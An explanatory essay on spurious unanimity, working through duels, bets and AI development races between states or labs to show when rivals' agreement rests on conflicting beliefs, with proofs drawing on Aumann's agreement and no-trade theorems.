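# When rivals agree to go fast because their beliefs about risk conflict

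## How can two rivals both want a contest that only one can win?

Two rivals can both prefer a fight or a race to calling it off, even when only one can win and the loser would lose far more than the winner would gain. Neither has to be reckless or confused, as long as each feels sure enough of winning. Economists and philosophers who study collective decisions call this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement on an option that arises because differences in beliefs offset differences in tastes. The phrase comes from a 1997 conference paper by the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin, later published in a journal as Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Fleurbaey's (2020) obituary of Mongin, *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, explains it with a war that both sides agree to because both are confident of winning.

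The phenomenon matters because agreement carries so much weight. When everyone affected by a decision wants the same thing, it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could object. Economists express this idea as the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. "Society" here means whoever has to judge on behalf of all, such as a policy-maker or an outside observer. The weak version of the principle applies only when every person strictly prefers the same option. A stronger version adds rules for people who are indifferent. Spurious unanimity is a problem even for the weak version, as a duel shows.

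### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight at dawn, though either can still back down. If they fight, one wins and the other dies. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at -5.

These numbers are utilities, which measure how much a man cares about each outcome compared with the others. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter, so multiplying all three by ten or adding seven to each would not change his choices. Compared with no duel, losing is five times as bad as winning is good.

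To decide, the man multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability he gives it and adds up the results. The total is his expected utility. If he puts his chance of winning at p, fighting gives him

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5.

Backing down gives him 0 for certain, so he wants to fight only if 6p − 5 is above zero, which means p must be above 5/6, or about 83 percent. (Gilboa and colleagues say "at least 85 percent", slightly more than the payoffs require.) The other man has the same payoffs, so if both want to fight, each must put his own chance of winning above 5/6. The two chances then add up to more than 1.66, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the men will win.

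Now suppose that both men use the same probability, whatever it may be.

| Chance that the first man wins | First man's expected utility | Second man's expected utility | Who wants to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | −4.4 | First man only |
| 70% | −0.8 | −3.2 | Neither |
| 50% | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| 30% | −3.2 | −0.8 | Neither |
| 10% | −4.4 | 0.4 | Second man only |

The two expected utilities add up to −4 in every row because one man always ends up with 1 and the other with −5. They therefore cannot both be positive. If the men share the same belief about who will win, at least one of them stays at home, and over most of the range of possible beliefs both do.

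This result depends on the payoffs. If the stakes were swapped, so that winning was worth 5 and losing was worth −1, each man would fight at any chance of winning above 1/6. Two men who both regarded the outcome as a coin toss would then both fight. The general test is the sum of the lowest chances of winning that the two rivals would accept. If the sum is less than 1, some shared belief about the odds can make both want to fight. If it is 1 or more, both will want to fight only when their beliefs conflict, as in the duel, where the sum is 10/6.

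The same structure appears in voting. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes two camps about to vote on an amendment, one for it and one against. Each thinks that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. Both are happy to adopt a two-thirds rule because each expects it to produce the outcome it wants.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe a variant in which the two sides start from identical beliefs. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with a status quo worth 0 to both. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. Neither can settle on a single probability for the state that favours Ann, but both consider anything from 20 to 80 percent plausible. Ann cannot declare the status quo at least as good as the reform,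 because at 80 percent she would gain 10 on average from the reform. Bob cannot either, because at 20 percent he would gain 10. So both decline to back the status quo, although the reform gives them a combined loss of 40 in either state. Declining to back the status quo is weaker than wanting the reform, but the example suggests that getting rivals to accept the same range of estimates may not be enough if each can then pick the estimate that suits them.

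### Tastes, beliefs and priors

Each gentleman's choice depends on his tastes and his beliefs. Utilities describe his tastes, meaning how much he wants to win and how much he minds dying. Probabilities describe his beliefs. These probabilities have to be subjective, measuring his own confidence, because nobody can look up the odds of this particular duel as they could for a fair coin. Governments and firms also have to make many decisions without known odds. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give the example of a hypothetical war in 2060, for which it is unclear that an objective probability exists.

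The standard theory of choice with subjective probabilities goes back to a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising expected utility, with personal utilities and probabilities. The rules do not fix the probabilities, so two people can obey all of them and still disagree about who will win a duel. As Mongin insists, the gentlemen's disagreement therefore does not make them irrational. He assumes that people are reflective and can give reasons for their preferences, and he attributes the problem to how those reasons conflict across the group.

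Both men favour fighting only when they disagree about who should win and also about who will win. If they shared the same belief about who will win, at least one of them would refuse, as the table shows. If they kept their different beliefs but both wanted the first man to win, valuing his victory at 1 and his death at −5, the second man would oppose the fight because he thinks the first will probably lose.

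Mongin's own example involves a bridge rather than a contest. An organisation offers to pay the full cost of a bridge between a small, poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life gone, and they expect the bridge to sweep it away by bringing in a flood of foreign goods and people. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that this unanimity should count for nothing with the organisation, because the citizens agree for opposite reasons. He also shows that one can construct infinitely many such cases for any two people in Savage's framework whose probabilities differ at all and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

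The men decide to duel based on their beliefs at dawn, which may differ from their priors, the probabilities each assigned before receiving any private information. Perhaps their priors differ because each has always thought himself the better shot, but they could also have started from the same prior. Suppose both accept that a man wakes up either steady or shaky, that a steady man always beats a shaky one, and that the duel is otherwise a coin toss. Suppose they also accept that only the first man is steady on 40 percent of mornings, only the second on 40 percent, both on 10 percent and neither on 10 percent. Each man knows only whether he himself is steady. A steady man reasons that there is an 80 percent chance his opponent is shaky, in which case he is sure to win, and a 20 percent chance his opponent is steady, in which case his chances are even. He therefore puts his chance of winning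 at 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5), or 90 percent. On the 10 percent of mornings when both are steady, both men make this estimate, even though they have the same prior.

The two men might still not fight. A shaky man would put his chance of winning at 10 percent and back down, so a steady man who learns that his opponent is willing to fight can infer that his opponent is steady too. His own chance then falls to one half, and he should go home. How far this reasoning applies depends on whether it is common knowledge that both men are willing, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

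### An apple for a banana

In most trade, two people want the same deal for different reasons, so such a difference isn't suspicious in itself. In an example from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana. If an apple is worth 2 to Alice and a banana 1, and the reverse is true for Bob, each starts with 3. After Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple, each has 4.

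They compare this with a bet. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill puts the chance at one third. Ann will get both dollars if the price is above $100, and Bill will get both if it is not. Ann expects two-thirds of $2, about $1.33, which is more than the dollar she has now. Bill expects the same, because he also thinks he has a two-thirds chance of winning. Mathematically, the bet is the same as the fruit trade, with "a dollar if oil is above $100" in place of the apple and "a dollar if it is not" in place of the banana.

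The bet differs from the fruit trade because someone must be mistaken. Alice can like apples while Bob likes bananas, but Ann's probability of two-thirds and Bill's of one-third cannot both be right. Under any single probability, the bet is worth $2 to the pair together, which is what they started with, so one can gain on average only if the other loses. The duel is a worse bargain because it leaves a man dead, while the bet only moves money between two people.

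One could reasonably try to talk Ann and Bill out of their trade. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) imagine somebody pointing out to such a pair that they are betting against each other, since the trade benefits one only if the probability is above one half and the other only if it is below. By contrast, it would be odd to try to talk Alice out of liking apples. But a fruit trade can also rest on conflicting beliefs. If Alice wanted apples only because she thought them healthier, and Bob thought the same of bananas, there would be something to argue about. Similarly, someone who buys a ring for $100 because he finds it beautiful is making an ordinary purchase. If he buys it because he believes it will show him the future, the sale happens only because he and the seller disagree about what the ring can do.

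Not everyone accepts that tastes and beliefs differ in kind. Savage derived utilities and probabilities together from a person's choices alone, and both can be read as just parts of a formula that describes those choices. On that reading, the oil bet is no more objectionable than the fruit trade. The 2014 paper accepts that this view is coherent but argues that people do not treat probabilities this way, since they ask experts about them, criticise one another's and revise their own when news arrives. It quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that one can sensibly ask for expert advice on probabilities but not on what one's tastes should be. That seems right for the duel at least, where a gentleman might ask an experienced marksman about his odds but would be unlikely to ask how much he should mind being killed.

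### What the agreement fails to settle

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society should not use the two men's agreement to justify the duel, but they also write that "we do not argue that a duel should not take place". Mongin takes the same position. He thinks that once the reasons conflict, the observer is not bound to endorse what everyone prefers or to prefer the opposite.

This restraint is easy to miss, because the duel lowers the two men's combined utility by 4 whoever wins. But that figure gives their utilities equal weight, and nothing in their choices shows that a unit of one equals a unit of the other. An observer who counted the first man's utility ten times over, and put his chance of winning at 95 percent, would get 10 × 0.7 for him and −4.7 for his opponent, a total of 2.3 in favour of fighting. Few people would defend those weights, but anyone who forbids the duel must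 defend some weights and some probability. The Pareto principle was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary. The 2004 paper goes on to prove a theorem about how society might combine its members' beliefs and tastes. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe the objection from spurious unanimity as fairly well accepted, though Mongin was judging the reception of his own argument.

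The two men's agreement to duel therefore raises two questions for an onlooker. What can he infer about their beliefs, and in particular, could two people who started from the same prior ever have agreed to fight? And if their agreement does not show that the duel serves society's interest, what would?

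## What must both sides believe to prefer a race that could end in disaster?

A race to build a dangerous technology may have no winner, because whichever side builds it first may set off a disaster that hits both. Each rival therefore has to weigh its chance of winning against the risk of that disaster.

Let W be the winner's gain, L the loser's loss and D the loss to each side in a disaster. All three are utilities measured against a mutual pause, in which both rivals hold back and each gets zero. Let q be the chance that the race ends in disaster, and p a side's chance of winning if it does not. A side's expected utility from the race is then

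(1 − q) × (pW − (1 − p)L) − qD,

and the side prefers the race to a mutual pause when this is above zero. The first part is the same calculation as in the duel, scaled down by the chance that the contest reaches a normal end. The second part is the disaster, which costs a side D whether or not it was ahead.

Now suppose that both sides hold the same belief. As in the duel, the chance of winning drops out when we add up their two payoffs, and the total is

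(1 − q)(W − L) − 2qD.

For any given risk of disaster, both sides can expect to gain under a shared belief about who wins only if this total is positive, which means that (1 − q)(W − L) must exceed 2qD. This condition is also sufficient, because if both sides believe the odds of winning are even, each expects half of the positive total. If W is no larger than L, no shared belief can support the race at any level of risk, even zero. The duel was such a case, with W at 1 and L at 5.

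### The worked race

In one hypothetical race, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −2 and a disaster is worth −100 to each side. If there were no risk of disaster, two rivals who both expected an even contest would want to race, because the winner gains more than the loser loses. If the probability of disaster is q, their expected payoffs add up to 8(1 − q) − 200q, or 8 − 208q. This is positive only if q is below 1/26, or about 3.8 percent.

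If both sides put the risk at 5 percent, each prefers the race to a mutual pause only if 0.95 × (12p − 2) is greater than 5, which requires a chance of winning above about 61 percent. Both sides can believe they have such a chance, though at most one can be right. If each puts its own chance at 80 percent, each expects 0.95 × (8 − 0.4) − 5 = 2.22 and prefers to race. If the second side instead accepted that the first had an 80 percent chance of winning, it would expect −4.62. Whenever the two sides agree on their chances of winning and put the risk at 5 percent, their expected payoffs add up to −2.4.

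| Chance of disaster | Chance of winning that a side needs | Sum of the two payoffs under a shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 8 |
| 1% | 25.1% | 5.92 |
| 3% | 42.4% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 60.5% | −2.4 |
| 8% | 89.1% | −8.64 |
| 10% | More than 100% | −12.8 |

Conflicting beliefs can therefore sustain the race only while the risk is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. Above that, even a side certain of beating its rival would rather pause. At a 10 percent risk, for example, a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 does not make up for a 10 percent chance of losing 100. Between 3.8 and 9.1 percent, two sides that agree on the risk can both want the race only through mutual optimism, meaning that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent.

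At a risk of 5 percent, two sides that share a belief can both prefer the race only if the size of the disaster, D, is below 76. If each side were certain it would win, both would accept the race with D as high as 190.

Adding up the two payoffs settles the matter only because the rivals have the same stakes. Suppose the second side values winning at 40 instead of 10, the risk is 5 percent, and everything else stays the same. The second side then needs only a 17 percent chance of winning to want the race. The first side still needs 61 percent. Since these add up to less than 100 percent, both can want the race while agreeing on the odds. If both think the first side has a 70 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff is 1.08 and its rival's is 5.07. A side that values winning enough may therefore join a race it expects to lose.

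The payoffs in the worked race are only an illustration, but the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) gives some idea of what people believe about the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. To support this figure, they cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. They also note that median forecasts for extinction are often nearer 5 percent, and that all such figures are very uncertain.

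At a 15 percent chance of disaster, nobody would prefer the race in the worked example to a mutual pause. A side that accepts this figure and is certain of winning will prefer a race only if a disaster is less than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. For two rivals with the same stakes and a shared belief, the limit is about 2.8 times, and only if losing does no harm.

Suppose the prize, W, is 20 instead of 10, while q and D stay the same. The highest risk at which two sides with the same beliefs would both prefer to race then rises from 3.8 to about 8.3 percent. But Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. A system powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage would also be very hard to survive if it went wrong. If they are right, anyone who raises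 W should probably revise the disaster terms too.

### What the race is compared with

The results so far depend on valuing a mutual pause at zero, and some well-known models of AI races use a different baseline. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early one, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, in which each competitor chooses a level of safety, the winner's level alone determines the chance of avoiding disaster, and every competitor gets zero in a disaster. If a mutual pause is also worth zero, a disaster is no worse than never having started, so D is zero. Then, as long as losing is no worse than a pause either, everyone with some chance of winning should want the race at any risk short of certain disaster. Roussel and colleagues depart from the 2016 model by allowing the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning.

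Models also differ over whom a disaster hits. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a parameter that runs from zero, where only the side that skipped its safety work suffers, to one, where its careful rival also loses everything. Varying it across that range made little difference in that model, where a disaster takes away at most what the players would have earned. It matters a good deal when a disaster is as bad as the one in the worked race. If only one side lost the 100 and the other got zero, both could believe the risk was as high as 7.4 percent and still prefer to race. That is almost double the limit when both suffer.

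A bigger difference is that in the worked race, neither side wins the prize if both pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses halts for a time to make its system as safe as possible, and one of the two states still wins. If both make the same choice, neither gains speed on the other, so each state's chance of winning is the same whether both race or both pause. Each state's expected payoff from a mutual race is therefore 85 percent of its payoff from a mutual pause, minus 15 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. This makes a mutual race worse than a mutual pause for any state with a chance of winning, even one that is certain to win.

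Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the same conclusion with a simpler argument in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. When both accelerate, their odds of being the one to develop it are as even as when neither does, so the shared harm leaves each worse off.

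In models like these, overconfidence about winning cannot make a side prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, because a confident side expects to win even if it waits. Confidence matters only if the side thinks a pause would make it lose the prize or share it with its rival. A government or company could easily believe this, particularly if the pause has no end date or its own lead comes from a temporary advantage.

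Both models also give the loser something. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the second country still benefits from using the technology once the first has built it. Suppose the loser in the worked example gained 2 over a mutual pause instead of losing 2. Rivals who shared the same beliefs could then both prefer to race at a risk of up to about 5.7 percent, so two rivals who both expected even odds and a 5 percent risk would both want to race. Whether an agreement to race at 5 percent requires conflicting beliefs may therefore depend on the fairly small question of how losers fare.

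Neither model allows for disagreement between the rivals. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

### Disagreeing about victory, danger and safety

Two rivals can disagree about who will win, how large the risk of disaster is, or whose technology is safer. In the worked example, only disagreement about who will win does much to make both prefer racing to a mutual pause.

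*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes an actor who expects to win and might therefore rationally prefer a race, with enormous gains for itself, to cooperation, which would constrain or share them. The paper rejects this reasoning, partly because no actor can be certain of winning. But a side can prefer the race without being certain. In the worked race, with a 5 percent risk, a 61 percent chance of winning is enough, and many people have been that confident about contests they went on to lose. The paper also objects, correctly, that the winner faces the same catastrophic risks as everyone else. The race inequality already includes this, since a side loses D in a disaster whoever was winning, and the side with an 80 percent chance of winning still expects to gain.

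Now suppose that the rivals agree about who is likely to win but not about the risk of disaster. Both expect even odds of winning, but one puts the risk at half a percent and the other at 3 percent. Both want the race, and their agreement is not spurious, because both would still want it if they shared the lower estimate. A disaster is worse than losing, so a smaller risk makes the race more attractive to either side. The same holds for any odds of winning they agree on, as long as each side accepts the race at its own estimate of the risk.

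Two sides that agree could still be badly wrong about the risk. If both put it at 1 percent and give themselves even odds of winning, each expects to gain 2.96. If the true risk is 5 percent, each should have expected to lose 1.2. An onlooker who knew the true risk would have good reason to object, but because both sides made the same mistake, not because their beliefs conflict.

The remaining disagreement, about whose technology is safer, comes up constantly in arguments about AI. An article in Time sets out the familiar worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may end up in the hands of a more reckless one. Two labs can each think this about the other. Suppose that each side of the worked race gives itself even odds of getting there first, and expects a 1 percent risk of disaster if it does and a 9 percent risk if its rival does. Its expected payoff from racing is

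½ × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100) + ½ × (−0.91 × 2 − 0.09 × 100) = 4.45 − 5.41 = −0.96.

If it lets the rival race alone, it expects −1.82 − 9 = −10.82. Racing is therefore much better than standing aside, but a mutual pause, at zero, is better than either. Each side's belief that it is the safer one can explain why it joins a race, but not why it would prefer the race to a mutual pause.

Each side's belief that it is the safer one makes very little difference to the value of the race. If both sides thought the risk was 5 percent whoever won, each would expect −1.2 from racing, compared with −0.96 when each thinks itself safer. A side that races wins only half the time, so it is as likely to face the 9 percent risk it assigns to its rival as the 1 percent it assigns to itself, and the average is still 5 percent. Even a side that considered its own technology perfectly safe would prefer the race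 to a mutual pause only if it put its rival's risk below about 8.2 percent.

The belief has more effect on the decision to stand aside. Suppose one side came to accept that its rival was safer, with a risk of 1 percent against its own 9 percent. It would then get −2.98 from standing aside and −1.44 from racing. It would still race, but its advantage from doing so would fall from 9.86 to 1.54.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who runs a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes two responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that destroys humanity. One is to build other machines first to prevent the destructive one, and the other is to try to stop anyone from building such a machine at all. A side that compares −0.96 with −10.82 is considering only the first response.

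The size of the disaster can cancel out when a side compares racing with letting its rival go alone. If the risk is q either way, a side that stands aside gets −(1 − q)L − qD. Subtracting this from its payoff in the race leaves (1 − q) × p × (W + L), which is positive however large D is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result in a more elaborate model, in which two players choose when to deploy a technology and the first to deploy takes nearly everything. The loss from ruin appears in both players' payoffs and cancels when each decides whether to wait. Tan calls the conditions under which both rush ahead despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the loss from ruin rises.

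The risk of disaster cancels only if it is the same whether one side races or both do. Suppose it is 1 percent when the rival races alone and 10 percent when both race. In the worked example, standing aside then gives −2.98 and joining with even odds of winning gives −6.4, so the higher risk is a reason not to join. The risk never cancels in the comparison with a mutual pause, because the pause carries no risk of disaster.

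### A test that needs only the payoffs

The worked race has two rivals and a handful of outcomes, but real decisions often affect many people with different stakes and have many possible outcomes. Trying every possible shared belief would then be hopeless, but there is a shorter test if the number of outcomes is finite. For each outcome, or state, we list what each person gains or loses from the option compared with the alternative. We then give each person a weight, which may be zero but not negative, and add up the weighted gains and losses in each state. A shared belief under which everyone strictly prefers the option exists exactly when no set of weights, other than all zeros, makes this sum at most zero in every state.

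In the duel, the men's gains are 1 and −5 if the first man wins, and −5 and 1 if the second does. With a weight of 1 for each man, the gains sum to −4 in both states, so no shared belief can make both want to fight. In the bet on the price of oil, the gains are 1 and −1 in one state and −1 and 1 in the other. Equal weights give a sum of zero in both states, which is enough to rule out a shared belief that makes both sides want to bet.

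One half of the proof starts from a shared belief that gives everyone a positive expected gain. For any allowed weights, the weighted sum of these expected gains is then positive. This sum equals the average, under the shared belief, of the weighted sums of gains in each state. An average can be positive only if at least one of the numbers in it is positive, so the weighted sum must be positive in at least one state.

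For the other half, suppose that no shared belief gives everyone a positive expected gain. Treat each state as a point whose coordinates are the different people's gains. In the duel, these points are (1, −5) and (−5, 1). The expected gains under a shared belief are an average of the points, so the possible expected gains fill the figure that has the states as its corners. In the duel, this figure is the line segment between the two points. By assumption, no point in the figure has all positive coordinates. The figure and the region of all-positive points are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in one of them stays inside it. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives weights, one for each person and not all zero, for which the weighted sum of gains at any point of the figure is no greater than at any all-positive point.

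None of these weights can be negative. If one were, we could make the weighted sum as negative as we liked by choosing an all-positive point with a large enough gain for that person. Some all-positive points are arbitrarily close to zero, so the weighted sum must be zero or less at every point of the figure. The states are corners of the figure, so the weighted sum is zero or less in every state, which completes the proof.

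Gilboa and colleagues prove an equivalent theorem in their 2014 paper on betting. Their weights add up to one and apply only to the people whom the option affects, and for every set of weights there must be a state in which the weighted average gain is positive. They allow infinitely many states, provided that each option has only finitely many outcomes. They prove the theorem using a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player receives whatever that person gains in that state. If both players pick at random, the first player's probabilities serve as a shared belief and the second player's serve as a set of weights. The result then follows from the minimax theorem for such games.

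They suggest reading the weights either as the importance that society attaches to each person or as the chances that somebody who does not yet know his place in society will turn out to be each one. Using the test does not require choosing the right weights. If every set of weights passes, a shared belief exists, and a single failing set shows that none does. A positive total at equal weights is therefore not enough to show that a shared belief exists. Suppose an option gave one side 10 and the other -1 in every state. The total would be 9, but no belief could make the second side want the option, and it fails the test with a weight of zero on the first side and one on the second, which gives a total of -1.

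Equal weights can mislead in the other direction too. Gilboa and colleagues give two proofs that a pure bet over money can never pass their test. One proof uses equal weights, which works if an extra dollar adds the same utility for everyone. If it adds 2 for one bettor and 1 for the other, a one-dollar bet gives gains of 2 and −1 in one state and −2 and 1 in the other, so the equally weighted sum is positive in the first state. Giving the second bettor twice the weight of the first makes both sums zero. In general, each person's weight should be the inverse of what an extra dollar is worth to them. The other proof doesn't use weights, so it is unaffected.

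In the worked race, the two sides gain 10 and −2 if the first side wins, −2 and 10 if the second side wins, and −100 each if there is a disaster. For the weighted sum of gains to be zero or negative when the first side wins, the second side's weight must be at least five times the first's. The reverse must hold when the second side wins. No weights can meet both conditions, so the race passes the test, and some shared belief supports it. One such belief is that disaster has a 1 percent chance and that each side is otherwise equally likely to win.

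This is consistent with the earlier result that no shared belief supported the race when both sides put the risk at 5 percent, because the test allows any belief, including ones that neither side holds. To keep the risk at 5 percent, it must be built into the payoffs. The side that is ahead then expects 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 4.5, and the side that is behind expects −1.9 − 5 = −6.9. Only two states remain, according to who is ahead, as in a duel with slightly different numbers. Adding the two sides' payoffs with equal weights gives −2.4 in both states, so the race fails.

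Gilboa and colleagues argue that the test should not hold rivals to the risk on which they agree, because once it is clear that somebody is wrong, everyone may be wrong, even about what they agree on. In one of their examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 and can put it into a joint project. The project pays Abigail 3 and Bart 0 in the first state, Abigail 0 and Bart 3 in the second, and 4 each in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both invest. Without the third state, the project would fail the test because it would return 3 in total on their combined 4, so no shared belief could make both expect to gain. With the third state, it passes, because both would expect to gain if they thought that state likely enough, although both consider it impossible.

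They admit that this opens a loophole. Anyone could justify a bad option by adding a state in which it brings everybody eternal bliss, so the test requires some care over which states to include. The worked race doesn't need a far-fetched state, only a very small risk of disaster. The answer probably depends on how small a risk anybody is prepared to defend. If the lowest defensible figure is 1 percent, the two sides could agree to race because of a belief that both might reasonably share, but if it is 5 percent, they can agree only because they disagree about who will win.

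The test doesn't require knowing what the rivals actually believe, which is useful when they have reasons to hide their beliefs. For the same reason, it can't show how those beliefs came to conflict, a question Gilboa and colleagues left open in a 2013 draft of the same paper.

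## When does agreement prove that rivals have no common prior?

Rivals who start from the same prior can reach conflicting beliefs by learning different things, as the steady-handed duellists did. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a simpler example. Two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. If they tell each other these estimates, both can work out that the two tosses gave one head and one tail, and they move to 1/2.

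Aumann then supposes that neither knows how many tosses the other had. One sees three heads and a tail, and the other sees one head and three tails. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but now neither can tell whether the other's estimate is based on one toss or many, so each may give more weight to his own tosses. Their estimates might still differ after a single exchange. Aumann's result implies that if they keep telling each other their revised estimates, the estimates will end up equal.

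A disagreement is therefore weak evidence about priors until both people know about it and have had the chance to learn from it. Making this precise requires a way to describe who knows what.

### Partitions and common knowledge

Suppose the world is in one of three states, a, b or c. Player 1 can tell only whether the state is c, so her information groups the states into {a, b} and {c}. Player 2 can tell only whether the state is a, so his information groups them into {a} and {b, c}. Economists call each grouping an information partition.

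A player knows a fact if it holds in every state of the group she is in. In state b, player 2 knows that the state is not a. Player 1 does not know that player 2 knows this, because she cannot rule out state a.

A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state one can reach by moving repeatedly between states that share a group in either player's partition. From b, player 1's group leads to a and player 2's leads to c, so only facts that hold in all three states are common knowledge here. The philosopher Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, pictures the states as points in a paddock, with red fences for one person's information and blue fences for the other's. A walker may climb any fence except where a red one and a blue one coincide. The ground he can cover is the smallest event that is common knowledge.

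Facts become common knowledge in fairly ordinary ways. Aumann mentions two people who see something happen and see each other there, and two people who tell each other their estimates and trust what they hear.

### The agreement and no-trade theorems

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. So mutual optimism cannot be common knowledge between two rivals with a common prior.

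Rivals who disagree may still share a prior, even if each knows the other's estimate. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, w, x, y and z, and the event "w or z". Player 1 can't tell w from x, or y from z. Player 2 can't tell w, x and y apart, but knows when the state is z. In state w, player 1 gives the event a probability of 1/2 and player 2 gives it 1/3. Player 1 knows player 2's estimate, because it would be the same in x. Player 2 knows player 1's estimate, because it is 1/2 in every state. But player 2 doesn't know that player 1 knows his estimate, because the state might be y, where player 1 couldn't tell whether it was 1/3 or 1.

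Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, carried the idea over to markets. Their no-trade theorem has three main conditions:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before any private information arrives, the traders' holdings leave no further deal that would benefit them all.
- The traders agree on how to read evidence, in that they give each signal the same probability once the facts that affect payoffs are fixed.

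Suppose traders have already made every useful exchange, and each then learns something in private. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as well as no trade, then everyone is indifferent to it. If the traders are all strictly risk-averse, the only such trade is no trade at all. Anyone who still wants to trade can only be looking for a favourable bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side is a sign that the bet is unfavourable.

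The traders may have different priors about the facts that affect payoffs, because they have already traded on those differences. Rivals in a race usually have had no earlier market in which to do this, so applying the theorem to them requires a version that assumes a common prior and takes the payoffs as given.

### The result for races

An option fails the weights test if some set of weights, none negative and not all zero, makes the weighted sum of the rivals' gains from it zero or less in every state. If the rivals have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that every rival expects to gain from such an option.

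To prove this, let M be the smallest event that is common knowledge, and assume that the common prior gives M a positive probability. If it were common knowledge that every rival expected to gain, each would expect to gain in every state of M. M consists of whole groups from each rival's partition, because a group that was partly inside M would let us reach the rest of it. Write π for the common prior and gᵢ for the gain of rival i. Her expected gain over M is then the average of her expected gains in the groups P that make up M:

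E[gᵢ | M] = sum over P of (π(P) / π(M)) × E[gᵢ | P].

Every term with a positive probability is positive, so the average is positive. The same holds for the other rivals, and because they share a prior, all these averages use the same probabilities over the same event. We can therefore multiply each by its weight λᵢ and add them up. The total is positive, since at least one weight is positive. But the total is also equal to

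E[sum over i of λᵢgᵢ | M],

which is an average of numbers that are all zero or less. That is a contradiction, so the rivals' expectation of gain was not common knowledge.

Aumann's proof of the agreement theorem averages probabilities in the same way, instead of gains. If player 1 gives an event probability r in every group of M, the common prior gives it probability r over M as a whole, and the same goes for player 2's estimate. The result about gains requires less information in one respect, because both players only need to be willing and neither has to announce a probability.

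The worked race passes the weights test, so common knowledge that both sides want it does not by itself prove that they have no common prior. Suppose it is also common knowledge that one side puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent. Averaging over M shows that a common prior would have to put the risk at 5 percent too. The two expected gains would then add up to −2.4, so they could not both be positive. Since both sides want the race, they have no common prior. The argument uses only one side's estimate of the risk, and any estimate of 1/26 (about 3.8 percent) or more would work.

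### Enthusiasm that disappears after an answer

We return to states a, b and c and assume that both players start out thinking them equally likely. Someone proposes a deal in which player 1 receives 3 from player 2 in state a, pays him 2 in state b, and receives 1 from him in state c.

| State | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | What player 1 expects | What player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
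| a | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | −3 |
| b | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In state b, both players expect to gain 0.5, even though they share a prior and one can gain only what the other loses. These expectations are not common knowledge, because player 1 thinks the state may be a, where player 2 would refuse. If player 2 accepts, player 1 can rule out a. She then knows the state is b, where she would lose 2, so she withdraws.

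In state c, player 1 knows the state, so she still wants the deal after hearing him accept. He can then rule out b, where she would have withdrawn. The state must be c, where he loses 1, so he withdraws. In state a he refuses at once. The deal therefore falls through in every state. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius 1982) shows that this happens quite generally. If two people share a prior and their partitions are common knowledge, simply discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

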